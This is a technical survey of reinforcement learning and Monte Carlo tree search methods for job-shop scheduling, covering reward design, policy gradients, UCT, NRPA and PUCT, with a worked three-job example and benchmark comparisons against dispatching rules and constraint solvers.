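# Reinforcement Learning and Monte Carlo Tree Search for Industrial Scheduling: Methods and Reward Design

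## Scheduling problems and how they become sequences of decisions

Industrial scheduling means assigning each job a time and a machine, track section or crew. The problem arises wherever jobs compete for the same equipment, as in factories, in mines and on railways that need repairs between trains. Planners mostly rely on rules of thumb or optimization software. Since the 1990s, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that raise a numerical score, called the reward. Some combine it with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible decisions and running more simulations on the promising branches. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known program to combine the two, learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

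Both methods optimize whatever the reward measures. If a shop manager wants orders out on time but rewards short schedules, the schedules will be short, but orders may still be late.

### The job shop and its variants

Most research on learned scheduling uses one model problem, the job shop. It has $n$ jobs and $m$ machines. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs one particular machine for a known processing time. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, state the task in its standard form: choose a start time $s_{j,o}$ for every operation $o$ of every job $j$ so as to minimize the makespan

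$$C_{\max} = \max_{j,o}\,(s_{j,o} + p_{j,o}),$$

where $p_{j,o}$ is the processing time. The makespan is simply the time at which the last operation finishes. Two conditions restrict the choice. An operation cannot start until the previous operation of its job has finished, and a machine works on one operation at a time, without interruption. One concrete set of jobs, machines and processing times is an instance.

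If all jobs visit the machines in the same order, the job shop is a flow shop. If an operation can run on any of several machines, perhaps at different speeds, the shop is a flexible job shop. The scheduler must then make two linked decisions, which machine runs each operation and in what order the operations run. *RESCHED* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the flexible job shop as its general case, because fixing the machine for each operation turns it into an ordinary job shop.

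In a dynamic job shop, some information becomes known only after work has begun, such as new orders, machine breakdowns and operations that overrun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026) models the arrival of new jobs. The scheduler makes a new decision whenever a job arrives or an operation ends, and it has no information about jobs that have not yet arrived.

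Makespan suits a fixed batch of jobs but means little in a shop where work keeps arriving. Rinciog and Meyer (2021), in *Towards Standardising Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Production Scheduling Problems*, suggest throughput as the natural replacement in that case. They also define measures based on due dates. If job $j$ finishes at time $C_j$ and is due at $d_j$, its lateness is $L_j = C_j - d_j$, which is negative for an early job. Its tardiness is $T_j = \max\{0, L_j\}$, so finishing early is no better than finishing on time. A firm can minimize the average, maximum, or total tardiness, or the number of late jobs, and these objectives can favor different schedules.

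### A three-job example

Suppose three jobs must each visit machine 1 and then machine 2. Job A needs 1 time unit on machine 1 and 4 on machine 2, written (1, 4). Job B is (3, 3) and job C is (4, 1). Job C is due at time 5, and the other two have no due date. If both machines process the jobs in the same order and every operation starts as early as possible, there are six possible schedules.

| Order | Makespan | C finishes at | C's tardiness |
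|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| ACB | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| BAC | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| BCA | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| CAB | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| CBA | 14 | 5 | 0 |

The shortest schedule, ABC, delivers C four units late. The shortest schedule that delivers C on time takes 12 units. Real shops usually face the same conflict between a short schedule and on-time delivery.

### Dispatching rules

The oldest way to schedule is to wait until a machine is free and then use a simple fixed rule, called a dispatching rule, to choose the next job from its queue. The rule might pick the job with the shortest processing time, the earliest due date, or the most work remaining. In the example, shortest processing time on machine 1 gives the order ABC, which happens to have the best makespan. Earliest due date puts C first and gives a makespan of 12 or 14, depending on how it breaks the tie between A and B. Most work remaining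 starts with B and does badly on both measures.

Rules like these are fast, easy to explain and widely used in factories, but on larger instances they produce schedules much worse than the best known ones. Xiao's group compared several methods on the job shop instances that Éric Taillard published in 1993, which remain a standard test. The figures below are optimality gaps, the percentage by which each makespan exceeds the best known value, averaged over the instances of one size (jobs × machines).

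| Method | 15 × 15 | 30 × 20 | 100 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest processing time | 54.8 | 66.0 | 41.0 |
| Most work remaining | 56.7 | 63.9 | 32.9 |
| Most operations remaining | 45.0 | 48.2 | 20.2 |
| Learned policy of Xiao and colleagues | 15.7 | 22.5 | 9.6 |
| CP-SAT solver, up to one hour | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The learned policy was trained only on small 10 × 10 instances and still beat every rule by a wide margin. It lost to CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, at all three sizes (bottom row), though the solver had up to an hour per instance and the policy needs only a short computation. A learned scheduler that "outperforms dispatching rules" may still produce worse schedules than a solver given more time.

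### Why exact solution is hard, and how far solvers get anyway

Three jobs on one machine can be ordered in six ways, few enough to list by hand. With $n$ jobs on $m$ machines, there are up to $(n!)^m$ ways to order the operations. For ten jobs on ten machines, that is about $4 \times 10^{65}$, though many of these orderings conflict with the sequence in which each job's operations must run.

A problem with a large number of candidate schedules can still be easy if a method can skip nearly all of them. Selmer Johnson's 1954 rule does this for two-machine flow shops. Jobs that are quicker on machine 1 go first, in order of increasing machine 1 time, and the others follow in order of decreasing machine 2 time. Applied to the example, the rule produces ABC without any search. *Complexity of Flowshop and Jobshop Scheduling* (Garey, Johnson and Sethi, 1976; a different Johnson) proved that finding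 the shortest schedule is NP-complete for flow shops with three or more machines and for job shops with two or more. No known algorithm solves every instance of these problems in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

That result concerns the worst case, and particular instances can be much easier. A 10 × 10 instance that Fisher and Thompson published in 1963 remained unsolved for 25 years, until Carlier and Pinson proved in 1988, after five hours of computing, that its best makespan is 930. *JSPLib*, a public record of the best known results kept by ScheduleOpt, the company behind the OptalCP solver, now lists it among the instances that a solver can solve and prove optimal in under a minute. Of the library's 332 standard job shop instances, 168 are in that group and 100 remain open. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. One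 instance with 50 jobs and 15 machines takes less than a minute, while one with 20 jobs and 20 machines, which has just over half as many operations, is still open.

The solvers behind these results mostly use constraint programming. The software keeps a range of possible start times for each operation and removes every value that would break a constraint. When it can remove no more, it tries one ordering of two operations, then the other. The older approach, mixed-integer linear programming, writes the same problem as linear inequalities over whole-number variables. According to *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), this older approach is competitive only on small job shops. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Constraint Programming Solvers* (2026) ran four constraint solvers for ten minutes on each of 332 instances. OptalCP proved optimality on 57.5% of them, with an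 average gap of 3.55%. Another commercial solver, Hexaly, performed best on industrial-scale instances.

Metaheuristics such as tabu search, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms do not prove that a schedule is optimal. They start from complete schedules and repeatedly change them, with some way of escaping local optima. Rihane, Dabah and AitZai (2025), in *Learning-Based Approaches for Job Shop Scheduling Problems*, describe the textbook approach of using exact methods for small instances and metaheuristics for the rest. The recent solver results make that approach look dated for the plain job shop. Heinz, Zvára and colleagues tested hybrids of an exact solver and heuristics on six kinds of problem and found that the solver alone was sufficient for the job shop.

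At the largest sizes, though, local search that exploits the structure of an instance still does best. Albrecht and colleagues worked on ten job shops with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations each. They gave the main one to an AI coding agent that had only open-source tools. The agent found that the machines stood idle about 90% of the time while each job was almost always being processed, so the longest job practically sets the makespan. It therefore wrote a program that fixes a target makespan $T$ and gives each operation a narrow window of start times that would keep its job within $T$. The program shifts operations inside their windows until no two overlap on a machine, then lowers $T$ and repeats. With the same computing budget on the same workstation, it ended 0.0–1.8% above the lower bound across the ten instances, against 2.6–5.8% for IBM's CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for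 Hexaly. A later version raised the number of instances solved to optimality to four.

Learned schedulers face strong competition on static problems, where all data are known in advance and there is time to compute. The case for learning is stronger in shops that need an answer within seconds or whose plans become outdated every hour, but even there the evidence is weaker than it appears. Rinciog and Meyer reviewed 37 publications on reinforcement learning for production scheduling and found that those dealing with random events compared their methods almost exclusively with simple heuristics. An obvious alternative for comparison would have been rerunning a solver, under a time limit, after each event.

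### Building a schedule one decision at a time

Reinforcement learning needs the problem expressed as a series of decisions with consequences, whereas a constraint solver considers the whole schedule at once. The standard form is the Markov decision process, whose main parts are states, actions, transitions and rewards. The state describes the current situation, and an action is one of the choices available in it. The transition determines which state follows, and the reward is a number the environment returns after each action. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a simple formulation for the job shop, in which the state is the partial schedule and the action is the next operation to place on an available machine.

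In the three-job example a state needs very little. Write it as the time $t_1$ at which machine 1 becomes free, the time $t_2$ at which machine 2 does, and the set of jobs left. Choosing a job with times $(a, b)$ changes the clocks to

$$t_1' = t_1 + a, \qquad t_2' = \max(t_1', t_2) + b.$$

The schedule ABC starts at $(0, 0)$ and passes through $(1, 5)$ and $(4, 8)$ to $(8, 9)$. The makespan is the final value of the second clock, 9. The difficulty of the problem comes from the maximum in the formula, since a job may have to wait for machine 2, or machine 2 for the job, depending on earlier choices.

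A state is Markov if it holds everything about the past that matters for the future. Xiao and colleagues prove a version of this for the flexible job shop. If two partial schedules agree on when machines and jobs become available and on what work remains, they can be completed in exactly the same ways. Their policy can therefore ignore how a partial schedule came about, and they report that including this history in its input can make learning worse. How much information the state needs depends on the objective. If the reward penalizes C's tardiness only at the end, the state must also record when C finished, because the two clocks alone do not preserve that.

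Designers also have to choose what counts as an action. It can be an operation, an operation paired with a machine, or a dispatching rule that then picks the operation. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses dispatching rules, with five familiar ones as the entire set of actions. This keeps the problem small and the decisions easy to interpret, but it makes some schedules impossible to produce. If the only rules were shortest processing time and earliest due date, the first job in the example would always be A or C. No good schedule in the example starts with B, so the restriction does no harm there, but nobody can check that by hand on a large instance.

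The transition is deterministic in a static job shop, as in the formula above, but partly random in a dynamic one, because the next event may be an unexpected order.

### Policies, value functions and policy gradients

A policy is a function, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, that assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in a given state $s$. A dispatching rule is a policy that assigns probability 1 to a single action. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose adjustable parameters, $\theta$, determine the probabilities.

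A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a state. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one definite action $\pi(s)$ in each state, Rihane and colleagues write it as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. If the policy chooses actions at random, the equation must also average over those actions.

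The example shows why a value is always defined for a particular policy. Let the reward be minus the makespan, given at the end, with no discount. After a first choice of A, a policy that picks the remaining jobs at random gives a makespan of 9 or 11 with equal probability, so the value is −10. After B it is −11.5, and after C it is −13. Under a policy that makes the best remaining choices, the values are −9, −11 and −12. A has the highest value under both policies, but in bigger problems a poor policy can make a good first choice look bad by following it with bad ones.

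Early reinforcement learning methods for the job shop mostly learned value estimates and used them to choose actions. Q-learning, the most popular method, keeps a table with one estimate for each state-action pair and updates the relevant entry after each step. The table soon becomes too large to store, so later researchers replaced it with a neural network.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs the policy to the end of a schedule, notes the total reward $G$, and compares it with a baseline $b$, typically the average result. Then it changes the parameters by

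$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Every action in a better-than-average schedule becomes more likely and every action in a worse one less likely. A policy that chooses at random in the example has an average makespan of 11.5. A run that produces ABC scores 2.5 better, so the update pushes up the probability of starting with A, and of following A with B. A run that produces CBA scores 2.5 worse and has the opposite effect on its own choices. The method never works out *which* decision made the schedule good. It relies on many runs to average out the undeserved credit, and that makes it noisy.

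Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the updates steadier. A second network, the critic, learns a value function, and from it the method estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$ of an action: how much better it turned out than the state had promised. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. With $\rho$ as the new probability of an action divided by the old one, it maximizes the average of

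$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the stated limits and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If the old policy started with A one time in three, and A looks good, the update gains nothing by raising that probability beyond 0.4 in one round. Five of the thirteen deep reinforcement learning studies that Rihane and colleagues tabulate for the job shop train with PPO. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose plain REINFORCE for their main results, so that any improvement would come from their state and network design and not from a better training algorithm.

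### Objective, constraint and reward

People often confuse objectives, constraints and rewards when they discuss these systems. The objective is what the firm cares about. A constraint is a condition that a schedule must meet to be valid. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives.

*Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) treats the order of operations and the capacity of machines as constraints, and the makespan as the objective. An action mask removes ineligible operations before the policy chooses, so the policy does not have to learn from the reward that a machine can process only one operation at a time.

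Scheduling objectives simplify what a firm wants. Of the 37 publications that Rinciog and Meyer reviewed, 18 minimize the makespan, although they think measures of timeliness are perhaps the most relevant to manufacturers. Makespan is probably popular more because it is easy to define and has decades of benchmarks than because factories demand it.

The reward can then differ from the objective in harmless or harmful ways. *Scheduling That Speaks* uses minus the makespan, given at the last step, so the reward and the objective are the same. Xiao and colleagues instead give a reward after every decision, equal to minus the increase in a lower bound on the makespan. These penalties add up to the final makespan minus the initial bound. The initial bound is fixed for a given instance, so the total reward ranks complete schedules in the same order as the objective. In the example, the bound starts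 at 6, the length of job B, and the total reward for the order ABC is −3.

Some studies have rewarded short queues at the machines while their stated target was the makespan. Queues and delays tend to go together, but the schedule with the least waiting is not always the shortest. Suppose a reward in the example penalized only the time that jobs spend waiting in front of machine 2. No job waits there under BCA, while job B waits one unit under ABC. BCA would therefore earn the higher reward, although its length is 12 and ABC's is 9.

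C's due date shows that the same fact about a shop can take any of the three roles. If lateness is simply unacceptable, the due date is a constraint: only the two orders that begin with C remain, and CAB is the better of them. If the firm would like C on time but has other concerns too, tardiness becomes part of the objective. And if a programmer wants the algorithm to take account of it, some term in the reward has to measure it. A common choice is a weighted sum, and for the three jobs it is

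$$\text{cost} = C_{\max} + w \cdot T_C,$$

where $T_C$ is C's tardiness and the reward is minus the cost. The cost of ABC is then $9 + 4w$, and that of CAB is 12 whatever $w$ may be. The penalty weight $w$ sets how many units of makespan one unit of lateness is worth. The processing times and due dates do not determine it, so somebody at the firm has to.

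## Monte Carlo tree search over schedules, without learning

Once scheduling is treated as a sequence of decisions, a program can search for a good sequence without first training a policy. The possible sequences for one instance form a tree. Its root is the empty schedule, each branch adds a decision, and each leaf is a complete schedule. Monte Carlo tree search suits trees that are too big to list in full. It stores a small part of the tree near the root and estimates how good each stored node is by completing schedules from there, usually at random. Each completion is called a rollout.

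### One simulation, step by step

The method repeats a cycle of four phases, known as a simulation:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program walks down the stored tree, picking a child at each node by a formula, until it reaches a node with an untried action.
2. Expansion: it adds the child for one untried action to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it completes the schedule from that child with a rollout and scores the result.
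4. Backpropagation: it adds the score to the running total of every node on the path back to the root, and adds one to each node's visit count.

The usual formula for selection is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. Boveroux, Ernst and Louveaux (2025), in *Investigating the Monte-Carlo Tree Search approach for the job shop scheduling problem*, write it as

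$$\mathrm{UCT}_i = \frac{W_i}{N_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i}},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of visits to child $i$, $W_i$ is the sum of the scores from those visits, $N$ is the number of visits to the parent, and $C$ is a constant that the user sets. The first term is the child's average score, so it favors children that have done well so far. The second term favors children with few visits. It shrinks whenever the program visits the child and grows slowly while the program visits the others, so no child stays neglected forever. A larger $C$ means more exploration. Users normally scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so that the two terms are comparable. *DyRo-MCTS* (2025) uses a variant called PUCT, which multiplies the exploration term by a prior probability for each action, often from a learned policy.

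In the three-job example, makespans run from 9 to 14, so (14 − makespan) / 5 converts them to scores from 1 down to 0. The table traces six simulations with $C = \sqrt{2}$. Its last three columns give the average score so far of the schedules that start with A, B and C, respectively.

| Simulation | Schedule | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ACB | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |
| 2 | BCA | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
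| 3 | CAB | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | ABC | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | BAC | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | CBA | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The program first tries each job once. The rollout from A happens to produce ACB, the worse of the two schedules that start with A, but A still has the highest average. Simulation 4 therefore returns to A, adds the child AB and finds ABC, the best schedule. A's average rises to 0.8, but the second visit lowers its exploration term, so its UCT value is 1.98, compared with 2.07 for B and C. A random tie-break sends simulation 5 to B, and simulation 6 goes to C. The values are now 2.14 for A, 1.84 for B and 1.54 for C, so simulation 7 returns to A.

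These six simulations produced each of the six schedules once, which is no better than listing them. A smaller constant would have focused the search sooner. With $C = 0.5$, simulations 5 and 6 would have stayed below A. A is the right branch here, but a small constant can also keep the search in a bad branch after a few misleading rollouts.

The final averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are the values of the three possible first decisions under a random policy, converted to the new scale. When they reach a set number of simulations or a time limit, many programs commit to the most promising first decision, discard the rest of the tree and restart the search from there.

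### What changes without an opponent

Programmers developed MCTS for board games such as Go, where a player cannot count on a winning line found in a rollout because the opponent may choose other moves. A static job shop has no opponent and no chance events, so the shop can carry out any schedule a rollout produces exactly as planned. The program can therefore store the best schedule it has seen and return it at the end, even if the average values favor a different one. In the trace, the program has the optimal schedule after four simulations, and later simulations cannot displace it.

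A branch of the search tree is as good as the best schedule in it. UCT ranks branches by their average result, but some implementations use the maximum instead.

### Random rollouts against dispatching rules

Runarsson, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Pilot, Rollout and Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods for Job Shop Scheduling*, compared MCTS with two simpler methods, a dispatching rule applied once from start to finish and the pilot method, also called the rollout algorithm. The pilot method tries each possible next job, completes the schedule with a dispatching rule, and picks the job that led to the best result. They show that the pilot method is a special case of MCTS, with a fixed rule in place of random rollouts.

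Their own tree search completes schedules at random. Instead of UCT, it uses a simpler scheme that picks a random child typically one time in ten and the best child so far otherwise. They generated 100 random instances of each of three sizes and computed the optimal makespans with an exact method. The table shows average optimality gaps in per cent. The rule in the first three rows is most work remaining.

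| Method | 6 × 6 | 10 × 10 | 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rule, applied once | 15.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Pilot method, 100 rollouts | 4.9 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Pilot method, 5,000 rollouts | 2.5 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| Tree search, 1,000 rollouts | 1.4 | 9.5 | 28.4 |
| Tree search, 5,000 rollouts | 0.7 | 7.0 | 23.2 |

Tree search was clearly the best method on the smallest instances. It found an optimal schedule for 72 of the 100, compared with 33 for the pilot method. On the 14 × 14 instances it fell far behind, and with 1,000 rollouts it did worse than a single pass of the dispatching rule.

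Runarsson and colleagues give two explanations for this, and the depth of the tree is the more convincing. A 14 × 14 schedule takes 196 decisions, with up to 14 options each. Each simulation adds one node, so 5,000 simulations, if spread evenly, would fill the first three levels of the tree and part of the fourth. Random choices make up the rest of the schedule. They also put the result down partly to their set-up, since a rule-based rollout takes about four times as long as a random one. That cannot be the main reason, because the pilot method needed only 100 rollouts to get within 15.6%, and even if each takes four times as long, they use far less computing time than 5,000 random ones.

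The pilot method depends heavily on the dispatching rule it uses. With shortest processing time, its gap at 14 × 14 was still 28.6% after 5,000 rollouts. Surprisingly, the tree search did worse when its rollouts used the three dispatching rules instead of purely random choices.

### Searching around a plant's own software

*Monte-Carlo Tree-Search for Leveraging Performance of Blackbox Job-Shop Scheduling Heuristics* (Wimmenauer, Mihalák and Winands, 2022) applies tree search to production lines with built-in scheduling software whose workings the supplier keeps secret. Planners on these lines cannot control individual machines and decide only the order in which jobs enter the line. An ordinary constraint model is of little use to them because they cannot write down how the line will behave. Tree search can still be used because it needs only a way to score a complete ordering of the jobs.

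Their method adds one job to the order at each decision. Scoring an order requires the job finish times that the plant's software would produce, but running that software for every rollout would take too long. They therefore trained a small neural network to predict a job's waiting time from the jobs just before it. The network is used only for scoring, not for choosing which branches to explore.

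With thousands of jobs, a node near the root has thousands of children. Wimmenauer's team therefore grouped similar jobs in a method they call hierarchical MCTS, which chooses first between groups and then within a group. In a test with 2,000 jobs of only three types on three identical machines, hierarchical MCTS ended 3.1% above the known optimum, compared with 10.0% for the shortest-processing-time rule and 18.4% for plain MCTS.

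Grouping made no difference on random job shops with 200 jobs and 10 machines, where the jobs have little in common. Plain MCTS still beat the rules there, ending 30.4% above a simple lower bound, against 44.7% for longest processing time first, the better of the two rules tested. Several refinements, such as more time for early decisions and parallel computing, brought the search down to 21.4% above the bound. Changing the objective required changing only the score, and when the team switched from makespan to maximum lateness, the search also beat the earliest-due-date rule.

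A planning system based on the method has run in the controller of an electroplating plant since December 2018. The plant has 110 machines and a limited stock of racks and carriers to move parts along the line. In six planning situations with 804 to 1,139 jobs, the new plans shortened the makespan by 8.2–13.7%, or 10.5% on average. Maximum lateness fell by only 1.7%, although it made up most of the score. The score added the maximum lateness to the makespan divided by the number of jobs, and this second term contributed little more than 1 point out of roughly 50 to 80. Wimmenauer and colleagues had no optimum or lower bound for the line, so they could compare the plans only with the plant's earlier ones and could not tell how much further the plans could be improved.

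### A benchmark from factory data

In most standard instances, every job visits every machine exactly once. But in the factory records that Boveroux and colleagues studied, jobs had between 1 and 20 operations each and could recirculate, or return to a machine they had already visited. The records covered 828 jobs, 51 machines and 6,057 operations, with some machines heavily loaded and others lightly used. They used these records to generate 20 artificial instances with similar statistics, each with 600–1,000 jobs and 50–70 machines.

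Their objective is the sum of the jobs' completion times, each multiplied by a weight for the job's importance. Unlike the makespan, this sum improves when any job finishes earlier, which matters to a firm that wants to send invoices sooner and hold less unfinished stock.

They proposed four ways to define an action. In each, the search picks from a short list of options and a dispatching rule does the detailed choosing:

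- The rule picks one operation, which starts as early as possible.
- The rule picks a whole job, and all its operations start as early as possible.
- The rule picks one operation, and the program may squeeze it into a gap that is too short for it.
- The rule picks a whole job, and the program may squeeze its operations into such gaps.

Suppose a machine stands idle for 6 minutes between two operations, and the operation to be placed takes 10 minutes. With a threshold of 0.6, the program may insert the operation there and push the later ones back, but with a threshold of 1 it may use only gaps of at least 10 minutes. The search chooses the threshold at each decision.

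Scheduling whole jobs reduces the depth of the tree from about 4,000–6,000 decisions to 600–1,000. The third definition was too slow to test because the program had to recompute the completion times after every operation. For the other definitions, the program ran six simulations before each decision. Each simulation made 30 random rollouts and counted only the best.

The table gives the average cost over the 20 instances, in hundreds of millions, for the best version of each kind. The least-work-first rule schedules the jobs with the least total processing time first.

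| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| CP-SAT solver | 1.714 |
| Least work first, no search | 1.646 |
| Search, single operations | 1.684 |
| Search, whole jobs | 1.679 |
| Search, whole jobs squeezed into gaps, one rule | 1.553 |
| Search, whole jobs squeezed into gaps, two rules | 1.542 |

The best version of the search produced schedules with 10.0% lower cost than CP-SAT's, but least work first also beat CP-SAT, by 4.0%. These results show that one solver did badly with one model, which is not enough to establish a clear win over constraint programming. Boveroux's team tested no other solver and does not say how long CP-SAT ran. A commercial solver might have done much better, since open-source solvers such as CP-SAT are often weaker than commercial ones on large instances, according to Albrecht and colleagues.

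The best version of the search beat the rule by 6.3%, which is the fairer comparison. The versions that fit jobs into gaps took 1 to 3.5 hours, which may be acceptable for a plan made overnight.

It is less clear that the tree search produced this gain. Without squeezing jobs into gaps, the whole-job search did worse than least work first, even though that rule was one of its three options and it could have matched the rule by choosing it every time. For the search over single operations, Boveroux's team blames the depth of the tree, since six simulations per decision are too few to pass useful estimates back up. The study did not test squeezing with a fixed rule and threshold and no search, so the 6.3% may owe more to how the program inserts jobs than to looking ahead.

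### Nested rollout policy adaptation

UCT improves the decisions near the root and leaves the later ones to chance. Nested rollout policy adaptation (NRPA), which Christopher Rosin introduced in 2011, stores no tree and improves the rollouts instead. It keeps a weight $w_m$ for every possible move $m$ and chooses among the available moves with probability

$$p_m = \frac{e^{w_m}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}.$$

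After each rollout, the program shifts the weights toward the best schedule found so far. It goes through that schedule step by step and, as Cazenave (2020), in *Generalized Nested Rollout Policy Adaptation*, formulates it, changes the weight of each move available at that step by

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + \alpha\,(\delta_m - p_m),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\delta_m$ is 1 for the move in the best schedule and 0 for the others.

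In the three-job example, let a move be the choice of a job, start all weights at zero and set $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the first rollout gives ABC. At the first step each job had probability 1/3, so A's weight rises by 2/3 and the other two fall by 1/3 each. At the second step B's weight rises by 1/2 and C's falls by 1/2. The third step changes nothing, because only C is left. The weights are now 0.67 for A, 0.17 for B and −0.83 for C. The probability that a rollout produces ABC has risen from 1/6 to 0.40.

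The algorithm repeats this at several nested levels. Level 0 is a single rollout. Level 1 makes $N$ rollouts, adapts its weights after each, and returns its best schedule. Level 2 runs level 1 $N$ times, each time from a copy of its own weights, and after each run adapts its own weights toward the best schedule returned so far. With $N = 100$, a level-3 search needs a million rollouts.

NRPA's update resembles REINFORCE, but it imitates the best schedule instead of weighing each schedule against an average. In this sense NRPA learns, but only about one instance, and its weights are reset for the next. If outcomes were random, imitating one schedule would be risky because its good result might not repeat, but in a deterministic shop the same decisions always give the same result.

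NRPA starts with all weights at zero, so its early rollouts are random. Cazenave adds a bias to each move so that a heuristic influences the choice from the start. He tested this on a difficult routing problem in which each stop has a time window. After 41 seconds, plain NRPA's best routes violated almost four constraints on average, while those from the version with a distance-based bias violated none.

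*Adaptive Bias Generalized Rollout Policy Adaptation on the Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling Problem* (2025) applies the method to shops where the program must also choose the machine. A move assigns an operation to a machine, and the bias favors moves that would finish earliest. A new variant also adjusts the biases during each rollout, using a lower bound on the makespan. The study compares eight methods on 212 instances. On average, the best schedules from plain MCTS were 52.9% above the best known makespans, and those from plain NRPA were 54.2% above them. The bias reduced NRPA's gap to 14.3%, and the adaptive variant reached 12.1%, so most of the improvement came from the simple heuristic behind the bias. A second level of nesting did not help the versions with a bias, perhaps because they had already reached a local optimum.

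One of the instances is a flexible version of Fisher and Thompson's 10 × 10 problem, with a best known makespan of 871. The adaptive variant reached 966 and plain MCTS reached 1,214. Constraint programming works better on these problems, according to the paper itself.

### Where other methods remain ahead

Plain tree search is most useful when planners can score a schedule but cannot model the shop for a solver, as on the electroplating line. It also handles unusual objectives easily, and it can stop at any time and return the best schedule found so far. These advantages matter less when planners can model the shop for a solver. On the standard job shop at 10 × 10, tree search was still 7.0% from the optimum after 5,000 rollouts, while a modern solver solves Fisher and Thompson's original 10 × 10 instance in under a minute.

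Metaheuristics have a different advantage: they revise complete schedules. Tree search builds each schedule from scratch, so correcting one bad decision means remaking all the later ones. Albrecht and colleagues report that a tabu search written by their AI coding agent improved the best known schedules for 11 of 32 open flexible job shop instances. Even in the 2025 NRPA study, adding a simple local search after each rollout improved every method except the adaptive variant.

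Hofmann, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Hybrid Monte Carlo tree search based multi-objective scheduling*. They used tree search to build complete schedules, then local search to move operations on the critical path, the chain of operations without slack that determines the makespan. On five standard flexible job shop instances, the combination found 15 of the 18 best known trade-offs between makespan, total workload and the load of the busiest machine, in a run of 120 seconds on an ordinary laptop. They also simulated an assembly plant for electric drives, where the program rescheduled after each breakdown or delay. In that simulation, the local search shortened the makespan by 12.7% on average, but by design it does little for other objectives, such as tardiness.

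## Guiding the tree search with learned policies and values

Unguided tree search struggles on larger job shops because it fills in most of each schedule with random choices. Neural MCTS guides the search with neural networks, usually trained on many other instances. A policy network estimates which actions are worth trying, and a value network estimates how well a partial schedule will turn out.

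The approach comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go using networks first trained on human games, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviews 129 articles that apply neural MCTS to other problems, from drug design to self-driving cars, but only six of the applications it lists are in production.

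### The PUCT formula

AlphaZero keeps the four phases of a simulation but changes how three of them work. In the selection phase it replaces UCT with PUCT and picks the child $i$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{PUCT}_i = Q_i + C\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N_i + 1}.$$

$N$, $N_i$ and $C$ mean the same as in UCT, and $Q_i$ is the child's average score, or 0 if the search has not visited it yet. PUCT adds the prior $P_i$, the probability that the policy network gives to the action leading to the child before any search. UCT has to try every action once, because its exploration term is infinite for an untried action. In PUCT that term is finite and proportional to the prior, so the search can leave an action with a low prior untried for a long time.

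For the first decision in the three-job example, with scores between 0 and 1 as before, suppose the policy network gives A, B and C priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the constant $C$ is 1. At the start every $Q_i$ is 0 and $N$ is 1, because the program has already evaluated the root. Each job's value in the formula therefore equals its prior, and the search tries A first. If A's average score stays at 0.9, the first twelve simulations all go to A, and the thirteenth tries B. UCT would try all three jobs in the first three simulations.

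A bad prior has the opposite effect. If the priors of A and C are swapped and the average scores of B and C stay at 0.6 and 0.3, the search needs more than 40 simulations before it tries A, the best first job. The review by Kemmerling and colleagues cites researchers who found that, in practice, policy networks can be very confident in poor predictions, which biases the search.

The expansion phase adds all of a node's children at once, each with its prior and a visit count of zero. In the evaluation phase, the value network replaces the rollout by estimating the final score from the partial schedule. Backpropagation works as before, using this estimate. When the simulations run out, the program usually chooses the action with the most visits.

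Replacing rollouts with a value network saves a lot of computation. A rollout from near the root of the search tree for a 15 × 15 job shop makes more than 200 decisions, while the network is evaluated once. But a rollout ends in a real schedule with a known makespan, and the network's estimate may be wrong.

Outside games, researchers combine these parts in different ways. The standard PUCT formula appears 39 times in the review and plain UCT 27 times. Value networks evaluate the nodes in 54 cases, and rollouts that follow the learned policy evaluate them in 26. Some programs also use the policy during expansion, adding only the more probable actions to the tree.

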